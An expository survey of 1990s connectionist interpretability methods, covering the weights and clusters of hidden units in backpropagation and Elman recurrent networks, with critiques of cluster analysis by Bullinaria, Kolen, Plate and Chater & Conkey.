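# Hidden-unit analysis and rule extraction in 1990s connectionism

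## Small networks, hidden units and what it means to decompose them

Connectionism is an approach in psychology and artificial intelligence that models thinking with networks of simple, neuron-like units. In the mid-1980s connectionists gained a practical general method for training such networks, and within a few years they had trained networks to pronounce written English or predict the next word of a sentence. They could easily measure how well a network performed, but it was hard to work out how it got from input to output. From the late 1980s to about 2000, researchers developed two families of methods for doing this. Hidden-unit analysis applies statistics to the activity inside a trained network. Rule extraction converts the network into something a person can read, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a diagram of states.

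Most of these networks were tiny by present standards. Some had fewer than ten units, which makes it possible to follow one by hand.

### Units, weights and a network that detects symmetry

A unit holds a number, its activation. In a layered network, activity starts at the input units, passes through one or more layers of hidden units and ends at the output units. Each connection has a weight, which can be positive or negative. To find a unit's activation, multiply each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, add up the products, add a constant called the bias, and put the total through a squashing function. The usual choice in this period was the logistic function, or sigmoid:

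σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A total input of zero gives an output of 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0. The curve matters because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single linear layer.

In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained a network with six input units, two hidden units and one output unit to recognize mirror symmetry. The output unit had to turn on when a row of six zeros and ones read the same from both ends. A network that connects the inputs straight to the output cannot do this, because no input on its own is evidence for or against symmetry. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the weights into the first hidden unit were 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. The second hidden unit had almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed.

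For the symmetrical pattern 101101, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0, and the second receives approximately 0. Both have a negative bias and stay off, while the output unit has a bias of 6.4 and comes on. For the pattern 101010, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 + 7.2 + 3.6 = 25 and comes fully on. Its weight to the output unit is −8.8, which lowers the output unit's total input to 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4 and its activation to about 0.08. Ignoring signs, the weights in each half of the row are 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, each about double the one before, like the places of a binary number. Each of the eight possible half-patterns therefore produces a different sum, which only its mirror image in the other half cancels.

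Few trained networks are as easy to explain as this one.

### Training by backpropagation

Nobody chose those weights. The training procedure, backpropagation, starts from small random values. (If all the weights started equal, all the hidden units would receive identical corrections and could never take on different roles.) It then repeats a cycle, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, derived in full:

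1. Present an input and compute every activation, layer by layer, up to the output.
2. Give each output unit an error signal, δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o), where o is its activation and t the target. The factor o(1 − o) is the slope of the sigmoid.
3. Give each hidden unit an error signal too. It has no target, so its signal comes from the units it feeds: add up their error signals, each times the connecting weight, and multiply the sum by the hidden unit's own o(1 − o).
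4. Change each weight by η · δ · a, where δ belongs to the receiving unit, a is the sending unit's activation, and η, the learning rate, is a small constant.

Each cycle adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total squared error. The slope factor is largest at an activation of 0.5, so the weights into units with activations near 0.5 change most. The designer never specifies what a hidden unit should respond to. Step 3 adjusts the unit's weights in whatever direction reduces the error at the output.

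### Simple recurrent networks

A layered network treats each input afresh, which is a handicap with sentences and other sequences. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, gave the network a memory by adding context units. After each step the network copies its hidden activations into the context units, one for one, through connections with a fixed weight of 1.0. At the next step the context units feed all the hidden units through ordinary trainable weights. The result is the simple recurrent network, or SRN. With x(t) for the input at time t, h(t) for the hidden activations and y(t) for the output, its operation comes to two lines:

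h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

y(t) = σ(V h(t) + c)

W, U and V are tables of weights, b and c are biases, and σ applies to each unit separately. The context units start at 0.5. Training uses ordinary backpropagation at each step and treats the copied values as extra inputs, without tracing the error further back in time.

The list h(t) is the network's hidden state. Much of the later analysis depends on treating it as a point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. With two hidden units the space is a square, and the point moves inside it as the network processes a sequence.

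Elman's smallest SRN had two hidden units. It read a stream of 3,000 bits and had to predict each next bit. Every third bit was the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two before it, meaning 1 if exactly one of them was 1. After 600 passes, the network's error dropped at every third bit, the only predictable one. One hidden unit was highly active when the inputs repeated, and the other when they alternated. Elman noted that a layered network shown both bits at once finds a different solution, so the logical function alone did not determine what the hidden units would do.

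### Why hidden units were a puzzle

Rumelhart and colleagues defined hidden units as those whose states the task does not specify. Perceptrons, an earlier kind of network, also had feature detectors between input and output, but engineers fixed the connections into them by hand and so knew what each one detected. With backpropagation, the network learned these connections, so researchers had to examine the trained network to find out what each hidden unit detected.

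A hidden unit's role could not be reliably guessed from the task, even when the network had only one. In their 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues first drew an XOR network by hand, with a hidden unit that comes on when both inputs are on and then cancels the output. They then trained a network of the same shape. After 558 sweeps through the four patterns, it had solved the problem with a hidden unit that came on when neither input was on, while the direct connections from input to output handled the case where both were on. The two networks give the same output for every input, but anyone who had inferred the trained unit's job from the hand-drawn design would have got it backwards. Much the same happened with a four-input network that had to distinguish odd from even numbers of ones. The simplest account of such a network is that its hidden units count the ones, but in this network they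 counted the zeros.

A second difficulty is that the code is usually distributed. In another of their experiments, a network had to copy whichever one of eight inputs was on to the matching output, passing everything through three hidden units. Three on-off units have exactly eight combinations, so one might expect a binary code. The network arrived at this one:

| Input that is on | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Hidden unit C |
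|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Unit B is on for inputs 2 to 5, which share nothing that sets them apart from the other inputs. Identifying an input requires the activations of all three units. This is a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many items. The intermediate values also matter, so any method that simplifies units to on or off risks giving different inputs the same code. Rounding 0.5 down to 0 does this to inputs 1 and 8, and rounding it up to 1 does it to inputs 6 and 7.

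Finally, the answer changes from one network to the next. The copying network often settled on a plain binary code, but not in this run. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, counted this variation among the main obstacles to explaining trained networks, because different starting weights and training patterns lead to different solutions. Some of the variation is trivial, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's behaviour. Even so, a finding about "unit B" holds for only one network unless someone can show what corresponds to unit B in the others.

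### Weight diagrams and their limits

The most direct way to examine a network is to draw its weights. In the standard diagram, which Geoffrey Hinton pioneered, each hidden unit has a panel with one rectangle per incoming connection. The rectangle is white if the weight is positive and black if it is negative, and its area shows the weight's magnitude.

Hidden-unit analysis had its best-known success with a network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained on two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same structure and 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or age. Six hidden units received the 24 person inputs, and a diagram of their weights was partly readable. One unit separated the English from the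 Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the units ignored nationality, so each English person had a code similar to that of their Italian counterpart. This let the network apply what it learned about one tree to the other. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the remaining four right, which is encouraging, but four facts are a very small test.

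The weights were relatively easy to interpret because every incoming weight came from a named input, whereas a weight between two hidden units connects two units without labels. To make the diagram easier to read, the researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update, so that only weights that helped to reduce the error stayed large. Shultz and Elman were less impressed with weight diagrams in general. They wrote that a diagram occasionally gives an insight, but often mainly shows how complicated the weights are and how much they differ between networks that learned the same problem.

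### Decomposition, localization and integrated systems

Biologists had faced a similar problem for much longer. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson identified two strategies that life scientists use to work out mechanisms. Decomposition explains a system by dividing it into parts or operations that together produce its behaviour. Localization assigns an operation to a particular physical part.

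In a summary of the book in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, Ylikoski distinguishes two kinds of decomposition. A structural decomposition lists the components, while a functional decomposition breaks the task into subtasks. Localization is the hypothesis that links the two. For a neural network, the structural decomposition is already known, since the program contains every unit and weight. Identifying the subtasks is harder, and the XOR example shows why one cannot simply infer them from the task.

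In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel (1997) makes the same point with James Watt's governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. The governor's spindle, hinged arms and valve linkage each do a distinct job, but these jobs do not match the steps of a program written for the same purpose.

Scientists often begin by assigning a whole ability to one place, as Paul Broca did in 1861 when he attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Ylikoski points out that even when such a claim is right, it identifies what produces the effect but not how. It is more useful to split the ability into subtasks and look for a part that performs each one. A part need not be a single continuous region or do only one job, so in a network it can be a pattern spread over many units.

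All of this assumes that the system can be divided reasonably cleanly into parts. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon made this assumption precise in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

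Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours the temperatures within each room will match, though the rooms may still differ. After a few days the whole building will be at nearly one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon put the heat-flow rates between every pair of cubicles in a table. When the cubicles are grouped by room, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks is close to zero. He conceded that very few of all conceivable systems have such a table, but he thought such systems were common in nature.

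In an SRN, the comparable table is U, the weights from context units to hidden units. Every context unit feeds every hidden unit, so any blocks would have to emerge in training.

Systems can also fall short of near-decomposability by degrees. In the easiest case, the parts have separate functions and each passes its results to the next. In what Bechtel and Richardson call an integrated system, the parts still have their own tasks, but they also feed back on and modulate one another, so one part can't be explained while ignoring the rest. Bechtel's example is a map of the macaque visual system with 32 regions and about 300 connections, roughly a third of those possible, in which different regions still process colour, shape and movement. *Discovering Complexity* has a separate chapter on "emergent" phenomena in interconnected networks, where behaviour arises from the interaction of many simple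 components and there may be no recognizable subtask to assign to any of them.

Not all connectionist networks belong at that end. Bechtel cites a 1991 system by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto in which a gating network chose among three separate networks for each input. The system had the simple task of reporting either where a letter was or which letter it was. Through training, it learned to use a network without hidden units for location and one with hidden units for identity. But the boundaries between the networks were there from the start, and a single pool of hidden units has no such boundaries.

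### What counts as a part

Researchers now ask similar questions about much larger systems, and three terms from that work are useful for comparison. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions, then passes the result through a small network with its own hidden units. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction will be easier to interpret than a single unit.

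Users of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that the parts of a network are directions in the space of activations. In the family-tree network, the parts seemed to be single units. They could also be groups of similar hidden states, the connections into an output unit, or the states of an abstract machine that appears nowhere in the wiring. A method can find only the kind of part it is designed to find, so the first question about each method is what its users take the parts to be.

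## Cluster analysis of hidden activations

Cluster analysis treats groups of similar hidden states as the parts of a network. If the state after "dog" lies close to the state after "cat", and both lie far from the state after "chase", the network probably treats "dog" and "cat" alike. Statisticians already had standard programs for sorting points into groups, and connectionists began to run them on hidden activations in about 1987. The method was attractive for networks with distributed representations because it compares whole patterns of activity, so researchers didn't have to work out what any single unit did.

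### Building the tree

Hierarchical cluster analysis of a trained network takes five steps:

1. Freeze the weights, so that the network stops learning.
2. Run a set of inputs through the network and record the hidden state that each one produces. Many researchers then average the states that belong to one item, such as every occurrence of "dog".
3. Choose a measure of distance and compute it for every pair of points. The usual choice is Euclidean, or straight-line, distance: d(p, q) = √((p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²), with one term per hidden unit.
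4. Merge the two closest points into a group. Work out the distance from this group to everything else, merge the closest pair again, and continue until only one group remains.
5. Draw the merges as a tree, with each join placed at the distance where the merge happened.

Step 4 needs a rule for the distance between two groups. Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, lists the three most common ones. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest members of the two groups, complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest members, and the third rule averages the distances over all pairs.

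Suppose that a network with two hidden units produces the states (0.9, 0.2) for "dog", (0.8, 0.3) for "cat", (0.2, 0.8) for "see" and (0.1, 0.9) for "chase". The distances are:

| | cat | see | chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.14 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| **cat** | | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| **see** | | | 0.14 |

"Dog" merges with "cat" at 0.14, and "see" merges with "chase" at the same distance. The two pairs then join at 0.78 under single linkage, 1.06 under complete linkage or 0.92 under average linkage. All three rules give the same tree because the pairs are far apart. When groups are less clearly separated, the choice of rule can change which items are grouped together.

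The program would also draw a tree for four points scattered at random. It outputs only the joins and their heights, so the researcher adds the labels "nouns" and "verbs" afterwards.

### Vowels and consonants in NETtalk

The first well-known application was to NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to convert written English into phonemes, the distinct sounds of speech (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987). It receives seven letters at a time and outputs the sound of the middle one. The version they analysed had 80 hidden units and was 95 per cent correct on 1,000 common words.

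About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once, so examining units one by one only partly explained how the network worked. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat" or as in "city". They averaged the hidden states for each of the 79 correspondences in the training words and clustered the averages, using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

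Vowels and consonants separated completely. Among the vowels, the next most important factor was the letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchy, apart from some details. This was an advance on reading weights, because researchers could compare the trees across networks even when no unit in one matched a unit in another.

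Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that one should look for the constant properties of a network in functional groups of cells, not in single neurons or synapses. The tree only weakly supports this, because it groups letter-sound pairs, each represented by a pattern over all 80 units, rather than the units themselves. It therefore doesn't identify any part of the network that handles vowels.

Some of the structure could also have come from the designers. The output units in this version stood for articulatory features, such as vowel height or the place in the mouth where a sound is made, so the training targets already separated vowels from consonants. Rosenberg removed this possibility by training another 80-unit version with a separate output unit for each phoneme. It learned from 16,000 dictionary words and got 90 per cent of the phonemes right in 1,000 new words. Rosenberg averaged the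 hidden states for each of 48 phonemes and measured the distance between two patterns as 1 − r, where r is their correlation.

Vowels and consonants again fell into separate clusters, with two exceptions, but below that level the organization was close to the reverse of what Sejnowski and Rosenberg had reported. The vowels grouped by sound, first by whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth and then by its height. The consonants grouped mostly by letter. For example, one cluster contained the first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test", all of which English often spells with a "t". The two studies differed in their output codes, training words, distance measures and the items they averaged, so it's impossible to tell which difference changed the organization.

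Rosenberg then asked why a network with no information about tongues should arrange vowels by tongue position, and found that it had learned most of this arrangement from English spelling. For ten vowels, he used the dictionary to count how often English spells each one with each letter. The vowels of "boot" and "book", which are pronounced with the tongue in similar positions, are both spelled about half the time with "o" and half with "u". From these percentages alone, he could reconstruct the front-to-back positions of the vowels with a correlation of 0.95, against 0.96 from the hidden units. For height, the correlations were 0.79 from the spellings and 0.96 from the hidden units. Ten vowels are few for a fit of this kind, though, and the 0.79 was not statistically significant.

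### Elman's nouns and verbs

The most influential tree came from the word-prediction experiment in Elman's 1990 paper. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, filling templates such as human noun, verb of eating, food noun to produce sentences like "woman eat cookie". Elman joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,000 words with no breaks between them. He then trained an SRN with 150 hidden units to predict each next word, using six passes through the stream. Every word had its own input unit, so the input codes for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash".

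Several words can usually come next in a sentence, so no network could predict the exact one. Elman therefore compared the network's outputs with the actual probabilities of each next word, given the sentence so far. The average error was 0.053, so the network had learned which words could follow and roughly how often.

He then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more, averaged the hidden states for each word and clustered the 29 averages. The tree divided first into verbs and nouns:

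- The verbs split into those that always take an object ("chase"), those that never do ("sleep") and those that sometimes do ("move").
- The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the animals into large ones ("dragon", "monster", "lion") and small ones ("mouse", "cat", "dog").
- The inanimate nouns split into food, breakable things, and a group with "rock", "book" and "car", which could be the subject of a verb such as "move".

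All of this came from word order, since the network had no information about size or edibility. What Elman labelled large animals were, for the network, words that came before certain verbs. James McClelland compared the task to learning a language by listening to the radio. The sentence generator already contained these classes, including one for aggressive creatures, so Elman knew what a successful tree would look like. He could therefore test whether the network had recovered the classes, but this also made it an easy case for the method, because a researcher with an unfamiliar task would have no such list to check the tree against.

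Elman also tested the trained network on an invented word, "zog". He generated another 10,000 sentences, replaced "man" with "zog" throughout, and ran them through the network once without further learning. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had occupied. Elman compared this to how people guess the meaning of a new word from its context.

A simpler explanation may be that the position of "zog" mainly reflected the words that came before it. Under backpropagation, an input unit that is off throughout training keeps its small random starting weights. Elman had left two input units unused. If "zog" was assigned to one of them, its input contributed almost nothing systematic to the hidden state, which depended mostly on the copied context.

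Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging a word's states over its contexts could produce such clusters even without learning, so Elman also clustered the individual occurrences. This produced the same tree, and no occurrence of a word fell in another word's branch. Within the branch for "boy", most occurrences at the start of a sentence formed one group and most at the end formed another, and "girl" divided in the same way. The hidden states therefore encoded both the word and something about its position in the sentence.

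Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, questioned whether such trees describe networks at all. Thornton cited a study by Finch and Chater, who counted which words appeared within two places of each common word in a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups. They clustered the counts directly, without a network, and obtained grammatical and semantic classes much like Elman's, and in some cases better. Thornton concluded that the cluster analyses primarily describe the statistics of the training text.

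Rosenberg's spelling counts support the same conclusion, but that conclusion is a little too strong. Elman's input codes contained no classes, so if the classes are in the hidden states, the network must have learned them from the sequence. Finch and Chater themselves drew this more moderate conclusion that the network successfully samples the statistics of its input. The tree doesn't show how the network does this or how it uses the result. Two quite different mechanisms that captured the same statistics could produce the same tree.

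### States and paths in the Reber grammar

In natural language it is hard to specify what a network ought to represent at each moment. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, avoided the problem by training SRNs on an artificial grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used in learning experiments. The grammar is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. To generate a string, start at node 0 and choose one of two moves at every node until reaching node 5:

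| Node | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T, go to 1 | P, go to 2 |
| 1 | S, stay at 1 | X, go to 3 |
| 2 | T, stay at 2 | V, go to 4 |
| 3 | X, go to 2 | S, go to 5 |
| 4 | P, go to 3 | V, go to 5 |
| 5 (end) | end of string | |

TXS and PTVV are both grammatical strings. Each letter appears in two places in the grammar, so the current letter isn't enough to tell which letters can come next. After the first X in TXXVV, the next letter can be X or S, but after the second X it can be T or V.

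The network had three hidden units and was trained to predict each next letter in 60,000 random strings from the grammar. After the first X, its hidden state was (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) and its strongest predictions were S and X. After the second X, the state was (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) and the predictions were V and T. In testing, the researchers counted a letter as predicted if its output unit exceeded 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter in it. The network accepted all 20,000 grammatical strings. Of 130,000 random strings, it accepted exactly the 260 that were grammatical.

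The researchers then clustered the hidden states from a small sample of strings. The clusters matched the nodes of the grammar. States that required the same predictions at the same node grouped together, whichever letter the network had just read. For example, one cluster contained the states after a final V or a final S, since both letters lead to node 5. This result was stronger than a tree of word classes, because the nodes are steps in a known procedure for solving the task. The copied hidden state specifies the current node, and the network combines it with the next letter to produce a state for the next node.

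The match was inexact because strings ending in VV, PS and SXS formed separate subgroups within the node 5 cluster. The network's hidden state therefore contained information about the path to node 5, which a finite automaton's state does not.

The match also depended on the network's small size. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained another network with 15 hidden units on the same task. It recognized the grammar just as well, but only nodes 4 and 5 still had a single cluster each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split up according to the previous move, although that move made no difference to what could come next. Counting clusters would therefore have overestimated the number of states the task required. Some networks with three hidden units had the opposite problem. They developed nearly identical states for nodes 1 and 3, which allow the same next letters, X and S, and could not tell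 the first X in a string from the second.

Cluster trees are more informative when researchers draw them at several points in training. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, does this for 12 strings from a simplified grammar. The hidden states already clustered by letter before any training. After 100 passes through the strings, letters with similar successors had moved together, and a letter produced almost the same state wherever it occurred. By about 700 passes, the states for a letter's two positions had separated. The second S now clustered with the second V, because both come at the end of a string. The network first learned what tends to follow each letter and only later learned to use the context.

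The path was irrelevant in the original task, so the researchers devised one in which it mattered. They trained a 15-unit network on 21 strings of at most eight letters. Near the end of a string, the length limit rules out some letters that the grammar would otherwise allow. Both P and V can follow TSSXXV, but only V can follow TSSSXXV, because the extra S means that an ending starting with P would exceed eight letters. The network learned to use this S from several letters earlier, and its output for P was 0.54 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

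A small change in the hidden activations was responsible. In the values printed in the paper, the two states are about 0.53 apart, in a space where the largest possible distance is about 3.87. The same network also had separate subgroups for the final V of a string, depending on the path, although it always predicted the end of the string after a final V. Distances and splits in the cluster tree are therefore an unreliable guide to differences in output. The researchers called such networks graded state machines because their states blend into one another and the gradations can carry information.

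### Words in the wrong clusters

Bullinaria (1997), in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, tested cluster analysis more stringently by checking individual words. He used a descendant of NETtalk with a window of 13 letters and 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as the task required, because he wanted a network that would degrade gradually when damaged, as a model of acquired reading disorders. After training on 2,998 one-syllable words, it pronounced all of them correctly, including many irregular ones. It also pronounced 98.8 per cent of a standard set of 166 made-up words correctly.

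Bullinaria averaged the hidden states for each of the 65 main letter-to-sound correspondences and clustered the averages. At first the clusters looked much like NETtalk's, with vowels, consonants and silent letters in separate groups. There were a few oddities, such as the ordinary "k" sound being grouped with the silent letters.

Then he clustered 72 individual words containing a single "i". The tree had one large cluster for the long vowel of "gibe" and another for the short vowel of "tint". But "give", which has a short vowel, was next to "gibe" in the long-vowel cluster, and "pint", which has a long vowel, was with "tint". A family of words ending in "-ind", pronounced with a long vowel, was also in the short-vowel cluster. The network pronounced every one of these words correctly, but someone looking only at the tree would conclude that it had learned the rule that a final "e" lengthens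 the vowel before it and had failed to learn the exceptions.

The averages could also misrepresent individual words. Bullinaria clustered 68 words containing "a" or "o" together with the averages for their sounds. Each average for the "a" words was near the middle of its group, but the averages for the "o" words were closer to one another than to the words they were supposed to represent. A tidy tree of averages can therefore be made of points that are not typical of any state the network enters.

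Bullinaria's explanation is that an output unit takes a weighted sum, so it responds to a hidden state's position along the direction set by its weights and is unaffected by differences at right angles to it. Euclidean distance, which the network does not use, counts differences in every direction equally. Most of the hidden activity for "give" and "gibe" is similar, as might be expected of words that differ by one letter, but the output unit for the short vowel needs only a difference along its own direction.

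An output unit can group the four words from the worked example differently from the tree. Suppose the unit has weights of 600 and 700 from the two hidden units, and a bias of −685. "Dog" gives it a total input of 540 + 140 − 685 = −5, and "see" gives 120 + 560 − 685 = −5. "Cat" and "chase" both give +5. After the sigmoid, the output is about 0.007 for "dog" and "see" and 0.993 for "cat" and "chase". The output unit therefore pairs each noun with a verb, whereas the tree puts the two nouns together and the two verbs together. This takes unrealistically large weights with only two hidden units, but with 300, many small differences in activation can add up to the same effect with modest weights.

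Clustering is also harder to interpret when the hidden layer is large, because the distances between points can be very similar. In the tree of "i" words, the average distance between two points was 3.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.8, and the other two trees had similar figures. In the four-word example, by contrast, the largest distance was more than seven times the smallest. When distances are this similar, small differences determine which words merge first. Bullinaria argued that points in a space with so many dimensions tend to spread out as evenly as possible, so that clustering them "doesn't make much sense anyway". This is too strong as a general claim, since his own tree of averages still separated most vowels from consonants, and he accepted that clustering can be useful when the exceptions are only noise. The surplus units were also not the whole problem, because the exception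 words still fell in the wrong clusters when Bullinaria retrained the network with only 30 hidden units.

The linear probes that researchers now use avoid this mismatch. A probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, as an output unit does, so it can separate "give" from "gibe" however close together their activations are. But the researcher has to decide in advance which property to look for, whereas cluster analysis can reveal a grouping that nobody thought to test.

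## Clusters that appear without training

Cluster analysis can also find groupings that training did not produce. A tree with nouns in one branch and verbs in another can result from averaging many states together, from the way a recurrent network mixes old states with new inputs, or from classes already present in the data or the output code. The most direct check is to run the same analysis on the network before training.

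### Averaging over contexts

Tony Plate warned Elman about averaging hidden states because each state depends heavily on the preceding inputs. Words of the same category tend to follow the same words, so their average hidden states will resemble one another even if the network has learned nothing. In reply, Elman checked that each occurrence of a word, or token, grouped with the other tokens of that word.

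An untrained network would probably pass this check too. In the SRN equations, the current word contributes W x(t) to the hidden units' total input. Each word has its own input unit, so this contribution is one column of W, the same every time the word occurs. The columns are random before training, but all tokens of "dog" still share one column that no other word uses.

Suppose that a stream alternates between a noun ("dog" or "cat") and a verb ("see" or "chase"), each chosen at random. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the squashing function. Let each word add a random vector of length 1 to the current state and another of length 0.3 to the next state, and treat all these vectors as being at right angles, which is roughly true of random vectors in a space with 150 dimensions. The distances between tokens are then:

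| Pair of tokens | Distance |
|---|---|
| "dog" after "see" and "dog" after "chase" | 0.42 |
| "dog" after "see" and "cat" after "see" | 1.41 |
| "dog" after "see" and "cat" after "chase" | 1.48 |
| "dog" after "see" and "see" after "dog" | 1.48 |

Every token is closest to the other tokens of its own word, as the check requires. The words also group by class. Under average linkage, the "dog" tokens are 1.45 from the "cat" tokens and 1.48 from the "see" tokens, so the two nouns merge before either joins a verb. Clustering the averages gives the same tree, with distances of 1.41 and 1.45. Elman's check can show that a word's tokens belong together, but it gives very little evidence about the branches above the words, which were the subject of Plate's warning.

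The margin between 1.45 and 1.48 is small, though. Random vectors are only roughly at right angles, so in a real untrained network chance differences could mix up some of the classes. Elman's tree also gives some evidence that training contributed. Plate's effect depends only on the words that come before. Elman's templates put only human nouns directly before "smell" and "sleep", but "smell" takes an object and "sleep" does not. Averaging alone would tend to group the two verbs together, but Elman's tree put them in different groups. One pair of verbs is weak evidence, and a tree from the same network before training would have been much better.

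### Contraction

Recurrent networks have another source of clusters that appear without training, which a single hidden unit can demonstrate. Suppose an untrained network reads a string of the letters "a" and "b", and its hidden unit has a state s between 0 and 1. When the network reads "a", the new state is 0.3s. When it reads "b", the new state is 0.3s + 0.7.

Whatever the old state was, the new state lies between 0 and 0.3 after an "a", and between 0.7 and 1 after a "b". The next letter shrinks both intervals again and moves them, which leaves four:

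| Last two letters, in order | Range of possible states |
|---|---|
| a, a | 0 to 0.09 |
| b, a | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| a, b | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| b, b | 0.91 to 1 |

The intervals don't touch, so a cluster program would find four groups. The tree would divide first by the latest letter and then by the one before it. With longer strings, each group would divide again by the third-last letter, on a smaller scale. This separation depends on the numbers in the rules. If the rules were 0.6s and 0.6s + 0.4, the states after "a" would run from 0 to 0.6 and those after "b" from 0.4 to 1, so the groups would overlap.

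A rule that always brings points closer together is a contraction. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková give the general result for an SRN in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. If every letter's rule multiplies distances by at most C, where C is less than 1, then two strings that end in the same n letters lead to states no more than Cⁿ√N apart, where N is the number of hidden units, however much their earlier letters differ. An SRN's rules are usually contractions before training, because the slope of the sigmoid is never more than 0.25 and researchers normally begin with small weights.

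Kolen (1994) used this in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* to challenge the cluster analyses of SRNs that Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues had trained on the Reber grammar, a small letter-string automaton. He borrowed the theory of iterated function systems, the mathematics behind many fractals. In this theory, each point has an address that lists the rules that led to it, most recent first. In a recurrent network with a fixed set of inputs, the address is the input string read backwards.

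Kolen made a network with two hidden units and drew all its weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two units, more than 99 per cent of such draws give a contraction. As in any SRN, the five letters shared the same recurrent weights and differed only in the constants they added. He then ran every Reber string of up to eight letters through the untrained network and clustered the states. Strings with the same last two letters fell into the same cluster.

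In this grammar, the last two letters determine the current node, if the start of the string counts as a letter. For example, an S after a T or another S always leads to node 1, while an S after an X or a P always leads to node 5. So even if a network only groups strings by their last two letters, all the strings in a group end at the same node. Kolen got similar results from another type of recurrent network, in which each letter also had its own recurrent weights.

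Kolen also fed the first network random letters, ignoring the grammar, and plotted 500 of the resulting states. They covered much the same regions as the states from grammatical strings, so the clusters reflected recent letters and contained very little information about whether a string was grammatical. He concluded that the discovery that researchers most often credited to recurrent training did not depend on training.

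### Classes in the data and the output code

Kolen's networks had learned nothing, but clusters in a trained network can be uninformative too, if the same clusters are already in the training data. Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by repeating Elman's word-prediction experiment with the same grammar and the same number of hidden units. They clustered the hidden states in several ways:

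- When they averaged the states by current word, as Elman had, the tree separated nouns from verbs poorly.
- When they averaged by the word that came next, the classes were much clearer.
- When they clustered the change in hidden state that each word produced, the tree was about as good as with the next word.

Chater and Conkey then calculated, for each word, the probability of every possible next word directly from the sentences, without the network, and clustered those probabilities. The resulting tree closely resembled the one from the hidden states averaged by current word. Statistical counterparts of the other two measures also gave similar results. They took this to mean that the structure of the data, not the kind of network, limited how good the clusters could be.

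This is a closer comparison than Thornton's, which set Elman's small artificial language beside counts from real messages. However, Chater and Conkey's network gave a worse tree than Elman's and also predicted worse, with an error of 0.2 against about 0.05. They suggested that their input code, which had one unit per word, might be the cause, but Elman's 1990 paper describes the same kind of code. If the better tree came from better learning, training does matter to the result, but two networks are too few to tell whether it did.

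Their best-looking measures also call for more caution than they used. The state just before a word can't depend on that word, because the network has not read it yet. Averaging states by the next word therefore removes the random column that keeps words apart in an untrained network, and leaves only the contexts the words share. In the alternating stream of nouns and verbs, the average state before "dog" would be identical to the average state before "cat". Plate's artefact is strongest in this measure, so clear classes from it are not evidence of learning.

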